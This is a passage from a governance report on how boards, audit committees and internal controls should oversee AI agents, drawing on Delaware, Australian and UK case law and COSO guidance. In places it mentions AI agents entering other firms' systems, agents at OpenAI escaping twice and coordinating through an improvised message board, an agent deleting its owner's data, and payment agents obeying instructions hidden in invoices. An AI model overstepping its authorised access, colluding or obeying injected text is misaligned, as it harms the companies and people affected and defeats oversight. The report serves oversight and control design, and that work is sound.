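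The directors argued that they had responded by ending one man's contract, opening an internal investigation and later suspending the other man. McCormick found these steps so weak that they supported an inference of bad faith. The company went on paying the first man and let him keep selling property. Against the outside lawyers' advice, it gave the investigation to its own employees, two of whom had helped to reject a complainant's request. It suspended the second man the day after victims sued, when he had just qualified for continuing payments.

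McCormick contrasted this with cases in which boards had responded adequately:

| Case | Warning | What the board did | Result for the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoPro (2020) | Online videos showed a defect in a product | Recalled the product within days | Claim dismissed |
| McDonald's (2023) | Evidence of widespread sexual harassment | Acted within a month, with a new policy, hotline and training | Claim dismissed |
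| Clem v. Skinner (2024) | A whistleblower's legal action over unlawful billing | Resolved the billing practices within months, while the audit committee kept the board informed | Claim dismissed |
| TransUnion (2024) | Problems complying with a regulator's order | Acted almost immediately, on outside counsel's advice, and followed up | Claim dismissed |
| eXp (2026) | Repeated reports of drugging and rape | Removed one man but kept paying him, and had insiders investigate | Claim allowed to proceed |

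Acting quickly clearly helped these boards, but the response also had to fit the size of the problem. Although withdrawing one faulty product can fully address a product defect, as McCormick pointed out, removing one person is not enough when the board has heard that dozens took part.

The same reasoning should apply to AI agents. Suppose a board learns that an agent has been entering other companies' systems. It switches off that agent but leaves a dozen others running with the same access because they bring in revenue, and it asks the manager who deployed the agents to investigate. A court could easily conclude that the board only appeared to act. A board that stopped all the agents, had someone independent find the cause and checked the results at its next meeting would be well protected from liability, even if the fix later failed.

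### What does not count as a warning

In August 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed the second case against Boeing's directors, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The suit concerned an accident in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. The shareholders argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags, and their complaint included 95 pages of extracts from the board's reports.

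The board had changed a great deal since the crashes. It discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders were in effect using the reports this system produced as evidence against the people who ran it. Zurn worried that this would make thorough reporting proof of disloyalty instead of good practice. If it did, a cautious board would ask for fewer reports.

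Many of the reports described ordinary business difficulties, such as inexperienced workers and defective parts from suppliers. Others were too vague. The board knew that the aviation regulator had opened investigations, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew the subject of those investigations. Some warnings were unrelated to missing bolts, including reports of debris left in aircraft and of retaliation against staff who did safety work for the regulator.

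The closest question was about what Boeing calls stamping, where a worker certifies a required step. The board received reports that some workers were certifying steps incorrectly. Management had introduced training and better tools, but acknowledged in its 2023 report that these had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a known problem that managers were still working on, and saw no need for the board to step in. A stricter judge might have treated two years without improvement as a warning in itself, so directors can't assume that every court would read such a report as favourably.

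Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarises the ruling as a three-part test. A red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that follows.

By that test, a quarterly report that agents exceeded their scope 40 times, with a plan to fix the causes, is normally a sign that the reporting works. A report that an agent overspent its budget would not count as a warning about a later intrusion into a customer's network. But directors would find it very hard to explain away a report that an agent entered that network last month, that the gap is still open and that the business wants to carry on.

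The shareholders had also hoped that a second failure after promised reforms would be judged more strictly, a "repeat offender" theory described in Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026). Zurn applied the ordinary test. A company whose agents escape twice, as OpenAI's did in July and September, would therefore not face a tougher standard the second time, though its directors would find it harder to say they had no warning.

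### Why courts treat law-breaking more strictly

Zurn drew on a long line of cases that separate business risk from legal risk. An earlier ruling that Zurn quotes says, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors constantly have to decide how much business risk to take, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to judge their choices. Directors have no such freedom to let the company break the law.

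In a 2022 case over the cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, the court observed that no Delaware ruling had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although it could imagine liability in an extreme case. It also treated how much a company does to protect itself from outside criminals as a business decision, unless a statute or regulation demands more. A court would probably start from the same position if criminals hijacked a company's AI agent and shareholders sued the board.

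In the PocketOS incident of April 2026, an agent deleted its owner's data. How much access to give an agent and how much to spend on backups are business decisions, even when they turn out badly. A board that had heard the backups were weak would probably still not be liable for the loss. But if the law requires the company to keep or protect the data, as it does with many medical and financial records, a warning that an agent can erase it is a compliance matter, and the board has to deal with it.

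Even the simpler case is in some doubt. Zurn cites one ruling under which a red flag can signal either law-breaking or some other impending "corporate trauma", and a second under which it must signal an obvious legal violation. An agent that could wipe out the company's only copy of its customers' data might count as a red flag under the first ruling but not the second. Zurn did not have to choose between them because Boeing's directors won under either.

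**An agent that intrudes on another firm** is a much more dangerous kind of incident for directors, because many countries have laws against unauthorised access to computers. The company itself may or may not break such a law when no employee intended the intrusion, but the legal risk is obvious. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

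Directors are not liable for a single intrusion that nobody expected, but their exposure to liability begins when they learn of it. If they then let the agent continue without seriously trying to prevent another, shareholders can argue that they knew the company might be breaking the law and chose to do nothing.

It would be worse if directors let an agent's misconduct continue because it was profitable. For example, the kitchen company's purchasing agent might find a password to a supplier's internal system and use it to see what other customers pay. The company saves money, and the board learns how but doesn't object. Under a 2011 ruling about the mining company Massey Energy, Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly have the company break the law for profit as disloyal. The legal scholar Robert Rhee, in a post listed under *duty of oversight* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, classes this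 as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. A shareholder would not need to argue about the company's reporting systems.

OpenAI's experience shows that poor communication inside a company can reduce its directors' liability, which is a gap in this area of law. The signals of May and June 2026 were closely connected to the attack on Hugging Face, but no public evidence shows that they reached a director before it. On facts like these, shareholders could not say that the board had ignored a warning. They would have to argue that it had made no genuine effort to stay informed, which is hard to show when the board has a safety committee. *Marchand* limits this problem for mission-critical risks but doesn't remove it.

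### Whether using AI triggers the duty by itself

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The Boeing ruling three months later did not concern AI. For now, lawyers are arguing by analogy with existing cases, and they disagree about how far those cases apply.

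Meson takes the broadest view of the duty. He describes the decision to deploy AI as "a Caremark event" and argues that directors can be exposed to personal liability before anyone switches the tool on. He also regards NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as mandatory in practice, though it is legally voluntary.

Parts of this argument go too far. Meson says that the need for board-level oversight depends on whether the AI bears on a risk at the core of the company's business, which excludes many tools. A board that overlooks a minor deployment has not acted in bad faith. He also accepts that courts have not yet developed a body of decisions citing the NIST framework by name. Following the framework would help directors show good faith, but Delaware law does not require it.

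Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not change the legal standard. Directors still breach the duty only through bad faith, and they do not have to understand how a model works. In his view, AI changes the evidence of good faith. A board would show good faith through records that it had asked what the system does, had someone test it, reviewed it periodically and made clear who must report problems.

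Matera is mainly concerned with AI that companies use to detect problems, such as software that screens transactions or sorts internal complaints. If the software misses a problem, the board has no warning to ignore. But the board may learn that the software itself is failing, which Matera treats as a different kind of red flag. He points out that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a rise. This matters for agents because companies increasingly use AI to monitor them. If a company with thousands of agents reports no scope breaches for six months, its directors should ask whether the monitoring works.

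Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and outside experts. Matera warns that this protection weakens if the board delegates everything and never rechecks whether its reliance is still reasonable. A supplier's assurance from two years ago, before the agent could make payments, would be a poor basis for the board's reliance today.

Bongiorno and colleagues also expect courts to apply the established principles. In an excerpt their law firm published, they add that opaque systems make it harder to work out what went wrong and to reassure a court afterwards.

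Others think oversight claims had already grown too broad before AI was involved. Yehonatan Shiman argued this in "How Caremark Has Become Oversized", a September 2026 post also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The post opens with an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers. That claim went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first of its kind involving a public company's director to do so, and the parties settled on the second day.

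In the Credit Glory case of December 2025, the judge raised a similar worry, warning of "doctrinal sprawl" and refusing to treat an officer's sexual harassment of employees as a breach of the duty of loyalty. McCormick openly disagreed in the eXp ruling. She noted that shareholders face many procedural hurdles, and that their lawyers, who are usually paid only if they win, have no reason to pursue minor harm. The D&O Diary (2026) suggests that she wrote her opinion with an appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court in mind.

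The courts' openness to oversight claims has varied. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, courts appeared more open to these claims for several years before the latest Boeing ruling. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, partners at the law firm Fried Frank, interpret that ruling as reducing directors' exposure to liability in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

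Matera's view fits the 2026 rulings best. Zurn and McCormick reached opposite results on very different facts, but both looked for bad faith, and neither asked whether the board had made the best decision. I see no reason why a judge would drop the bad-faith requirement because software caused the problem. It is harder to predict whether judges will treat an agent's misconduct as a legal risk or a business risk, and that will probably depend on what the agent did.

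### The suits already filed over AI

Shareholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but not over agents that exceeded their authorised scope. On 30 June 2026, a Microsoft shareholder brought a derivative suit against 14 of the company's directors and officers in federal court in Washington State, The D&O Diary reported. The complaint alleges that the defendants knowingly allowed Microsoft to infringe copyright in developing its AI products and misled investors about its AI strategy. An Adobe shareholder had filed a similar suit in April.

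The Microsoft complaint alleges that the board received regular reports and approved the key decisions about AI. If so, people chose the conduct that the shareholder objects to, and the case resembles *Massey* more than *Marchand*. A scope breach differs because nobody chose the agent's action. Shareholders would have to show that directors deliberately failed to prepare for it or ignored earlier signs, which is usually harder to prove.

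These suits are still a useful guide to how a claim over an agent might arise. In both, outsiders accused the company of breaking the law, and a shareholder then blamed the board for the cost. If an agent broke into another firm's systems, the victim or a regulator could sue the company first. A shareholder could then bring a derivative suit to recover the company's losses from its directors.

### How shareholders get the board's records

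Shareholders can't use the court's usual powers to demand evidence while trying to show that a derivative suit should proceed. Zurn confirmed this in an earlier ruling in the Boeing case, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Shareholders have to rely on what they can obtain under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets those with a proper purpose inspect certain company records.

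Boeing's shareholders made extensive use of their right to inspect company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. Boeing's directors pointed out, in an argument reproduced by Mondaq, that the shareholders had accepted that these documents gave them "more than enough information". Delaware amended Section 220 in 2025 so that it mainly covers formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. Those records now matter even more, because they may be nearly all that a judge sees when deciding whether a case can continue.

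The records can help either side. When shareholders quote a document in their complaint, the judge may read the rest of it. The Boeing complaint quoted the alarming parts of many reports, but Zurn found management's corrective plans in the same reports. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon also note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the company had slowed production for the sake of quality, which undercut the claim that it put output before safety.

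eXp's directors argued that they had not known about the assaults because the minutes of their 2020 and 2021 meetings contain no discussion of them. McCormick refused to draw that conclusion. She found it hard to believe that nobody had told the board about an accusation that had spread widely on social media, and the shareholders allege that one director raised the subject at two meetings whose minutes omit it. Minutes that don't mention a serious problem can therefore suggest that the board never discussed it, or that the board discussed it and hid the discussion.

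If an agent entered a customer's system, useful minutes would record the incident, that directors asked whether other agents could do the same, that they told management to suspend those agents, and that they checked at the next meeting. A minute saying only that "management gave an update on AI" would be of little use. Debevoise and Akin Gump both advise boards to keep detailed records of this sort as they go along. No Delaware rule prescribes that level of detail, but a board without it may have trouble proving its good faith.

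An agent's own logs may show that the company's systems recorded a breach as it happened, as the transcripts of OpenAI's agents did. Such a record does not prove that any director knew about the breach. The logs would be powerful evidence if the case went further, but shareholders may not be able to get them in time to prevent a dismissal.

### Directors' duties in Australia and the UK

Directors in Australia and the UK can breach their duties through carelessness alone. Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires the care and diligence that a reasonable person would show in the director's position. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, and sets a higher standard for a director with special expertise. A former software executive on the kitchen company's board might therefore have to ask better questions about its agents than the other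 directors do.

UK law also voids any provision that exempts directors from liability to the company for negligence, whereas Delaware lets companies use their charters to excuse directors' lack of care. If the kitchen company's directors never asked which agents it had, a Delaware court would require evidence of bad faith, but an English or Australian court could simply ask whether a reasonable director would have found out.

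Australian courts have been strict with directors who rely too heavily on management. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that wrongly classified large short-term debts as long-term. The Federal Court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error, even though managers and auditors had already reviewed them. The same reasoning might apply to a board that approves a report on the company's AI agents without noticing that it omits those with access to the bank accounts.

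Blycha and colleagues argue that the duty extends to agents that staff use without the company's approval. They believe this is happening inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. They reason that directors ought to have foreseen harm from such agents because they must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. They also argue that no responsible director could authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They wrote the paper to promote a legal registration system for agents, and they cite no ruling that applies these duties to an agent. But their reading of the duty of care seems sound, especially now that so many incidents are public.

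Section 180 of the Australian law also protects business judgements, provided directors make the decision in good faith, inform themselves about it to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that it serves the company. This would help a board that accepted an agent's risks after considering them, but not one that never considered them.

The Australian regulator, ASIC, can take directors to court and seek penalties, so a case does not depend on a shareholder being willing to sue. It can also take the company to court. In *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), the Federal Court found that a financial advice firm had breached its licence obligations by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. The ruling covered only the company's duties, but it shows that an Australian court will examine whether security measures were adequate without first looking for bad faith.

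## Which committee should oversee AI agents, and what falls to the audit committee?

The full board can oversee AI agents or give the job to a committee, and US law mostly leaves that choice to the directors. They have less freedom with agents that pay bills or keep the books. Because those agents affect the company's accounts, part of overseeing them falls to the audit committee, whatever the board decides about the rest.

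### Full board, audit committee or technology committee

The case for full-board oversight is strongest where agents are central to the business. Under *Marchand*, a risk of that kind needs regular attention at board level, and only the full board can weigh the agents' earnings against the harm they might cause. The main weakness is lack of time, because a board that meets six times a year to discuss an entire company is unlikely to study which agents can change a supplier's bank details.

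An audit committee already does similar work, meeting around each set of results and hearing directly from the internal and external auditors. But Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that a committee focused on risk may neglect the strategic side of AI. In the survey for Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, 82% of the audit committee chairs and members who responded described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. Deloitte surveyed close to 250 people with the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms.

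A technology or risk committee can spend more time on AI agents and recruit directors who understand them. Federal Reserve rules require large US banks to have a risk committee, but most other companies can choose whether to have one. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead widened the work of an existing committee, usually audit. A drawback of a separate committee is that its members may not see the findings that internal audit sends to the audit committee.

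Some boards divide AI oversight. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps the main responsibility for AI, while its audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, a second committee covers classified programmes, and a third covers training in AI ethics. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) describes this arrangement and two simpler ones, in which Citigroup uses its technology committee and Meta uses a committee for privacy and product compliance.

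Most listed US companies have not disclosed any board oversight of AI. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that 245 of 3,048 companies, or 8%, disclosed board-level oversight of AI as of January 2026. Disclosure is much more common among the largest companies. Wenger, who works for Glass Lewis, which also advises investors, reviewed the documents that S&P 100 companies sent shareholders before their 2025 annual meetings and found that 54% described board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63% named a committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% named the full board.

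According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup* (2025), the accounting firm EY reviewed 80 of the Fortune 100 and found that 40% had assigned oversight of AI to at least one committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21%. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that around seven in ten large companies in Europe now have board oversight of AI.

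All these figures measure disclosure, which can understate or overstate how much a board does to oversee AI. They also cover AI in general, so they don't show how many boards have looked at agents. Companies seem readier to disclose the risk than to say who is responsible for it. By 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

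The audit committee is a sensible default for overseeing AI agents at an ordinary company without a technology committee, provided the board writes the job into the committee's charter and takes something else off its agenda. A company that trains powerful agents, or uses them where a mistake could injure people, probably needs both a committee with technical members and regular discussion by the full board.

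Dividing the work among committees creates a risk that no committee oversees some agents. The audit committee may assume that the technology committee is watching the agent that negotiates with customers, while the technology committee regards it as a sales matter. The board can prevent this by keeping one list of agents and naming the committee responsible for each. It also has to make sure that committee hears about incidents, and it is still unclear whether this happens at OpenAI.

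### What US rules require of an audit committee

The audit committee's required duties come mainly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock exchanges' listing rules. None of these rules is specific to AI agents.

Under Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, the audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the external auditor and resolves disagreements between the auditor and management. It must also set up procedures for complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

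A clerk who notices that the payments agent ignores its limit has a complaint about internal accounting controls, and the audit committee must have a procedure for receiving it. An engineer who notices that an agent has entered a customer's network may have nothing to report under this rule. The board can extend the complaints hotline to cover both, so that staff don't have to work out which kind of problem they have found.

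The New York Stock Exchange also requires a listed company's audit committee to discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk, and requires the company to have an internal audit function. Under the exchange's commentary, management remains responsible for managing the risks and another committee may take the lead on them, but the audit committee must still review the process in a general way. A New York-listed company therefore cannot leave oversight of AI agents entirely to a technology committee. Nasdaq requires neither a discussion of risk policies nor an internal audit function.

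The board decides who oversees the rest. An audit committee's standard legal duties do not include approving a policy on AI ethics, reviewing agents that screen job applicants or asking whether an agent could hack another company. Many boards have already given the audit committee work beyond its standard legal duties. Risk Management Magazine reports that 75% of S&P 500 companies name the audit committee as responsible for cybersecurity.

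Directors who agree to add oversight of AI agents to a committee's charter should be prepared to carry it out. Under Delaware law, shareholders must still show bad faith, whichever committee is responsible. But if a charter requires a quarterly review of AI agents and the minutes show that the committee never held one, shareholders can argue that its members knew what their job was and didn't do it.

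Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years beginning in 2026, the boards of companies it covers should declare whether their material controls worked, or explain why they have not made that declaration. These controls include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so an agent with no connection to finance could be relevant to the declaration.

### When an agent pays bills or keeps the books

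The SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as management and directors have authorised. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the US Securities Exchange Act separately requires listed companies to have accounting controls that give the same assurance. A payment that is owed, accurate and correctly recorded can therefore still reveal a control problem if it was made without authorisation.

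An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice has much the same weakness as an employee fooled by a fake email. The nearest precedent is a 2018 SEC report on nine listed companies whose staff had sent criminals nearly $100 million in total after receiving emails from people posing as executives and suppliers. The SEC took no action against the nine companies, but warned companies to consider such threats when designing their accounting controls.

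An audit committee needs to know who authorised the agent. Traditional systems record which person approved a payment, but when an agent approves it, the record may show only the name of a software account, and the human decision came months earlier, when somebody set the agent's scope. Magee (2026), in *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, imagines a committee asking management who authorised that scope and whether any person reviewed the result. Magee, a director of the consumer products company WD-40, believes most management teams could not reconstruct the trail. This opinion is consistent with the surveys in which few companies could follow an agent's path from instruction to outcome.

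The committee should then ask whether one agent combines duties that the company normally keeps apart. In a well-run payments department, one person adds suppliers, another approves invoices, another releases the money, and someone else compares the bank statement with the books. Stealing money then usually takes two dishonest people, and a second person might notice a mistake. An agent that does all four jobs removes this protection, because it can create a supplier, pay it and mark the payment as checked.

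Dividing the duties among four agents does not necessarily restore the separation between them. If the agents share an account, each can do what the others can. If they run on the same model, they may all accept the same false invoice. They may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did through their improvised message board. For large payments, it seems safer to leave at least one of the duties to a person or to conventional software with fixed rules.

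Finally, to reconstruct what the agent did, the company needs records made at the time and stored where the agent cannot alter them. Running the agent again cannot reliably show what it did, because a generative model can respond differently to the same invoice, and the supplier may have updated the model since. If asked for its reasons, the agent generates new text, which may not describe what happened.

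### What COSO recommends

The most detailed guidance on these problems comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five US accounting and auditing associations. The SEC requires management to judge its financial controls against a recognised framework, and companies usually choose COSO's, last revised in 2013. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which COSO published on 23 February 2026, applies that framework to AI systems, including agents.

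Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat COSO's new guidance as building on the 2013 framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook. The guidance is not law, but it will probably influence what auditors expect because it gives them a common list of things to ask for.

COSO keeps the framework's five parts: the control environment (who is responsible), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. It then sorts AI into eight categories by what the system does. Two of them fit the agents discussed here. One covers automated processing and reconciliation of transactions, and the other covers agents that carry out tasks in several steps with little human input. Sorting by function is more useful than sorting by product, because a supplier can add an agent to accounting software the company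 has used for years.

Each system should have a named owner with the authority to change it. The company should list its AI uses and search periodically for any that staff adopted without approval. COSO wants directors to know how the company uses generative AI and oversight bodies to be able to challenge management, ask for independent checks and order corrections.

COSO gives particular attention to changes in an agent's limits. In its example, an agent that matches records in the accounts may post an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person. To change the threshold, the company needs approval from more than one party and a record of the evidence. The company then checks a sample of the entries posted after the change and keeps monitoring the model.

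COSO also separates the people who can configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. At the kitchen company, an engineer could enter a new payment limit, but the finance director and a second person would have to approve it. By the same logic, the agent's account should not be able to change the limit.

These precautions would achieve little if they covered only the number, because an engineer can widen what an agent does by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to another system, and a supplier can change its behaviour with a new model. COSO therefore treats instructions, connections and model versions as settings that need access controls and approval for changes. It wants companies to reassess the risk before any significant change takes effect, including one made by a supplier. Companies may find it hard to do this for a supplier's changes unless the contract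 requires notice.

For controls over financial reporting, COSO distinguishes between using AI and relying on it. Suppose an agent matches entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after seeing only the agent's output, the company is relying on the agent. The company must then keep the agent's instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items, COSO accepts that the company may need less evidence about the agent.

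A report on a control failure begins with its severity, cause and extent. The cause might be badly written instructions, poor data, an incorrect setting, or a model change that bypassed the approval process. COSO recommends telling the people who must fix the failure and keeping a log of the cause, correction and follow-up tests. When a deficiency has a material impact, the board or its committee should also receive an action plan and a timetable.

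Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US listed company to disclose significant control deficiencies to the audit committee, even if nothing has gone wrong in the accounts. The company therefore should not use that last COSO recommendation as its rule for informing the committee. Waiting for a material impact could mean missing this legal duty.

COSO also suggests that companies may need to redefine what counts as a control failure, because generative AI does not give the same answer every time. They might accept a range of performance instead of a simple pass or fail. This makes sense for matching invoices, where even a careful clerk makes some mistakes, but much less sense for a spending limit. A company can enforce a $10,000 limit in the payment system itself, so it has no reason to tolerate an agent that stays within it only 98% of the time.

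### An example with 300 payments

Suppose the kitchen company has listed its shares in New York and raised its agent's limit to $10,000. The agent must send larger invoices to a finance manager, who checks that the goods arrived and the price is right. The limit appears only in the agent's instructions, and the payment system does not enforce it. Over five months, the agent releases 300 payments above the limit without sending them to the manager. They average $21,000 and total $6.3 million.

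Staff later examine all 300 and find one error, a $42,000 invoice that the agent paid and recorded twice. The company has set materiality, the size of error likely to matter to investors, at $4 million.

The finance director might reasonably feel relieved. The company owed nearly all of the $6.3 million and recorded it properly, so it is not an error in the accounts. The duplicate payment is about 1% of the materiality threshold, and the supplier will refund it.

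This shows that the accounts are very nearly right, but not that the control was good enough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, addresses this in Auditing Standard 2201. The severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one actually occurred. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material misstatement, the company has a material weakness.

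The agent sent out $6.3 million without the manager's check, which is more than one and a half times the materiality threshold of $4 million. About 191 payments of average size would have to be wrong for errors to reach that threshold, and staff found only one wrong payment. That many errors would be extremely unlikely if the agent's mistakes were occasional and unrelated.

But an agent's mistakes are often related. After a faulty update, it might pay every large invoice twice. A criminal who finds wording that fools the agent can reuse it in a hundred invoices. And $6.3 million is not the most that could have gone wrong, because nothing described so far would have stopped one false invoice for $4 million. Under the PCAOB's standard, transactions expected in future periods also count, and the agent would have continued if nobody had noticed.

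The company probably has a material weakness unless another control, known as a compensating control, would have caught an error of that size. The compensating control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, and it must have been working while the agent was exceeding its limit.

| Other control during those five months | Would it catch a $4 million error? | Likely result |
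|---|---|---|
| None | No | Material weakness |
| A manager compares monthly spending with the budget and investigates differences above $5 million | No, it is too coarse | Material weakness |
| A second agent, using the same account and data, reviews the payments | Doubtful, because one fault or attack could affect both agents | Probably a material weakness |
| The payment system blocks invoices that lack a matching order and delivery record, neither of which the agent can edit | It would catch most false invoices, but perhaps not duplicates | Depends on whether something else catches duplicates |
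| Staff check every payment above $10,000 against orders, deliveries and suppliers' statements before the company closes its monthly accounts | Yes, if they do it carefully | Probably a significant deficiency |

A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve attention from those who oversee financial reporting. Three hundred failures to apply an approval limit would probably qualify as one, even with a good monthly check.

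Who found the duplicate also matters. If staff found it in their monthly check, the company has some evidence that the check works. If the supplier called to return the money, the company learned of the error by luck, and the auditor will want to know why staff missed a $42,000 error. The company's later review of all 300 payments cannot count as a compensating control either, because the company did it only after discovering the problem.

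In one of COSO's cases, a compensating control caught an error by an AI process. The process estimated a company's unpaid expenses from past invoices, and it failed to record a monthly cost when a supplier moved to quarterly billing. Staff noticed the gap when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, but the check delayed the monthly accounts and contributed to a correction the following month. Whether the check was good enough would depend on how large an error it could have missed.

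Competent accountants could disagree about some of the classifications in the table, and management will prefer the milder ones. The audit committee should therefore ask to see the reasoning, and especially the evidence that the compensating control operated in all five months.

### Certifications, the external auditor and internal audit

The chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Among other things, they certify that they have told the external auditor and the audit committee about all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in financial controls. In the example, they must therefore report the agent's 300 payments under either likely classification. How soon directors should hear between those reports depends on the company's escalation thresholds, which set what staff must report and how fast.

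They must also report any fraud, however small, that involves managers or employees with a significant role in financial controls. This would not cover an agent's own mistake, because an agent is not an employee, but it would cover an employee who had secretly removed the limit to pay a friend's company.

The officers can still sign if there is a material weakness, but management must assess its financial controls as of the last day of the financial year and cannot call them effective if the weakness exists on that day. If a company with a December year-end finds the problem in June, makes the payment system enforce the limit, and tests the repair over several months of payments, it may be able to report effective controls. If it finds the problem on 20 December, it probably won't have enough payments before year-end to show that the repair works.

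The company must also disclose any change during a quarter that has materially affected its financial controls, or is reasonably likely to. Handing most supplier payments to an agent could be such a change, even if the agent works perfectly. Finance staff should consider this before the agent starts, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry at the end of the quarter.

Officers may have to certify controls less often, because the SEC has proposed semiannual reporting (CAQ, 2026). If companies can report twice a year and choose to do so, an agent could exceed its limit for longer before the next certification.

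If the external auditor has to give an opinion on financial controls and concludes that a material weakness existed at year-end, that opinion must be adverse. The auditor can still approve the accounts, usually after more testing. It must report material weaknesses and significant deficiencies to the audit committee in writing.

The auditor's work does not count as one of the company's controls. If the auditor finds a material error that the company's own controls missed, that is a sign of a material weakness under the PCAOB standard. Management therefore can't defend the payments agent by saying that the auditor would have noticed any material error.

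An auditor also cannot test a control that left no evidence. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) reports that in the CAQ's spring 2026 survey of audit partners, 26% cited insufficient documentation of AI models, assumptions and decision logic, and 33% cited a lack of in-house AI expertise and control capability. Deloitte recommends that management agree early with its internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. For the kitchen company, that means deciding which logs to keep, and for how long, before the agent pays its first invoice, because the company cannot recreate March's logs the following January.

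Internal audit can look more closely and more often than the external auditor. In a test environment, it could give the agent an invoice for $10,001 and see whether the payment goes through. It could also compare the current limit with the last one the finance director approved, and check whether the same person requested and approved any change. COSO recommends that companies periodically repeat automated reconciliations by hand, which would show whether the agent's matches are right.

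Internal auditors should not design the limits they will later test, because they would be reviewing their own work. They also need enough technical knowledge to question the engineers' account of how the agent works. If they lack it, the audit committee can press management to hire or borrow someone who has it, or can itself pay for an outside specialist.

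## Which incidents should reach the board, and how quickly?

Few laws state which incidents a company must report to its board. US listed companies must report significant control deficiencies to the audit committee, but only those affecting financial reporting. Financial firms face more specific rules. New York's financial regulator requires a firm's security chief to report material cybersecurity issues promptly to the board or senior officers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and similar firms to tell their management body about major technology incidents and explain the impact, the response and any new controls. Neither rule is specific to AI agents.

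Other companies mostly have to write their own escalation thresholds. Without them, the decision to escalate often falls to the person responsible for the agent, who has few facts and hopes the problem is minor. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not hear about everything staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI wrote in November that its decisions about model risk "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group, whereas a threshold would make that review mandatory.

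Director associations advise boards to set escalation thresholds but leave the details to each board. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026), an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, recommends documenting the thresholds so that nobody overlooks an ambiguous failure, and naming a committee with the authority and expertise to oversee incidents. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) treats late escalation as a warning sign about a company's governance. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (AICD, 2026) tells boards to agree with management on what to measure and how often to report it.

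This advice isn't binding, but a company that ignores it may find its oversight harder to defend. The *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), from the US nonprofit EqualAI, lists questions courts have examined in other oversight cases, including whether management had to keep the board informed, whether warnings in management's reports reached directors, and whether management withheld reports.

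### What companies escalate now

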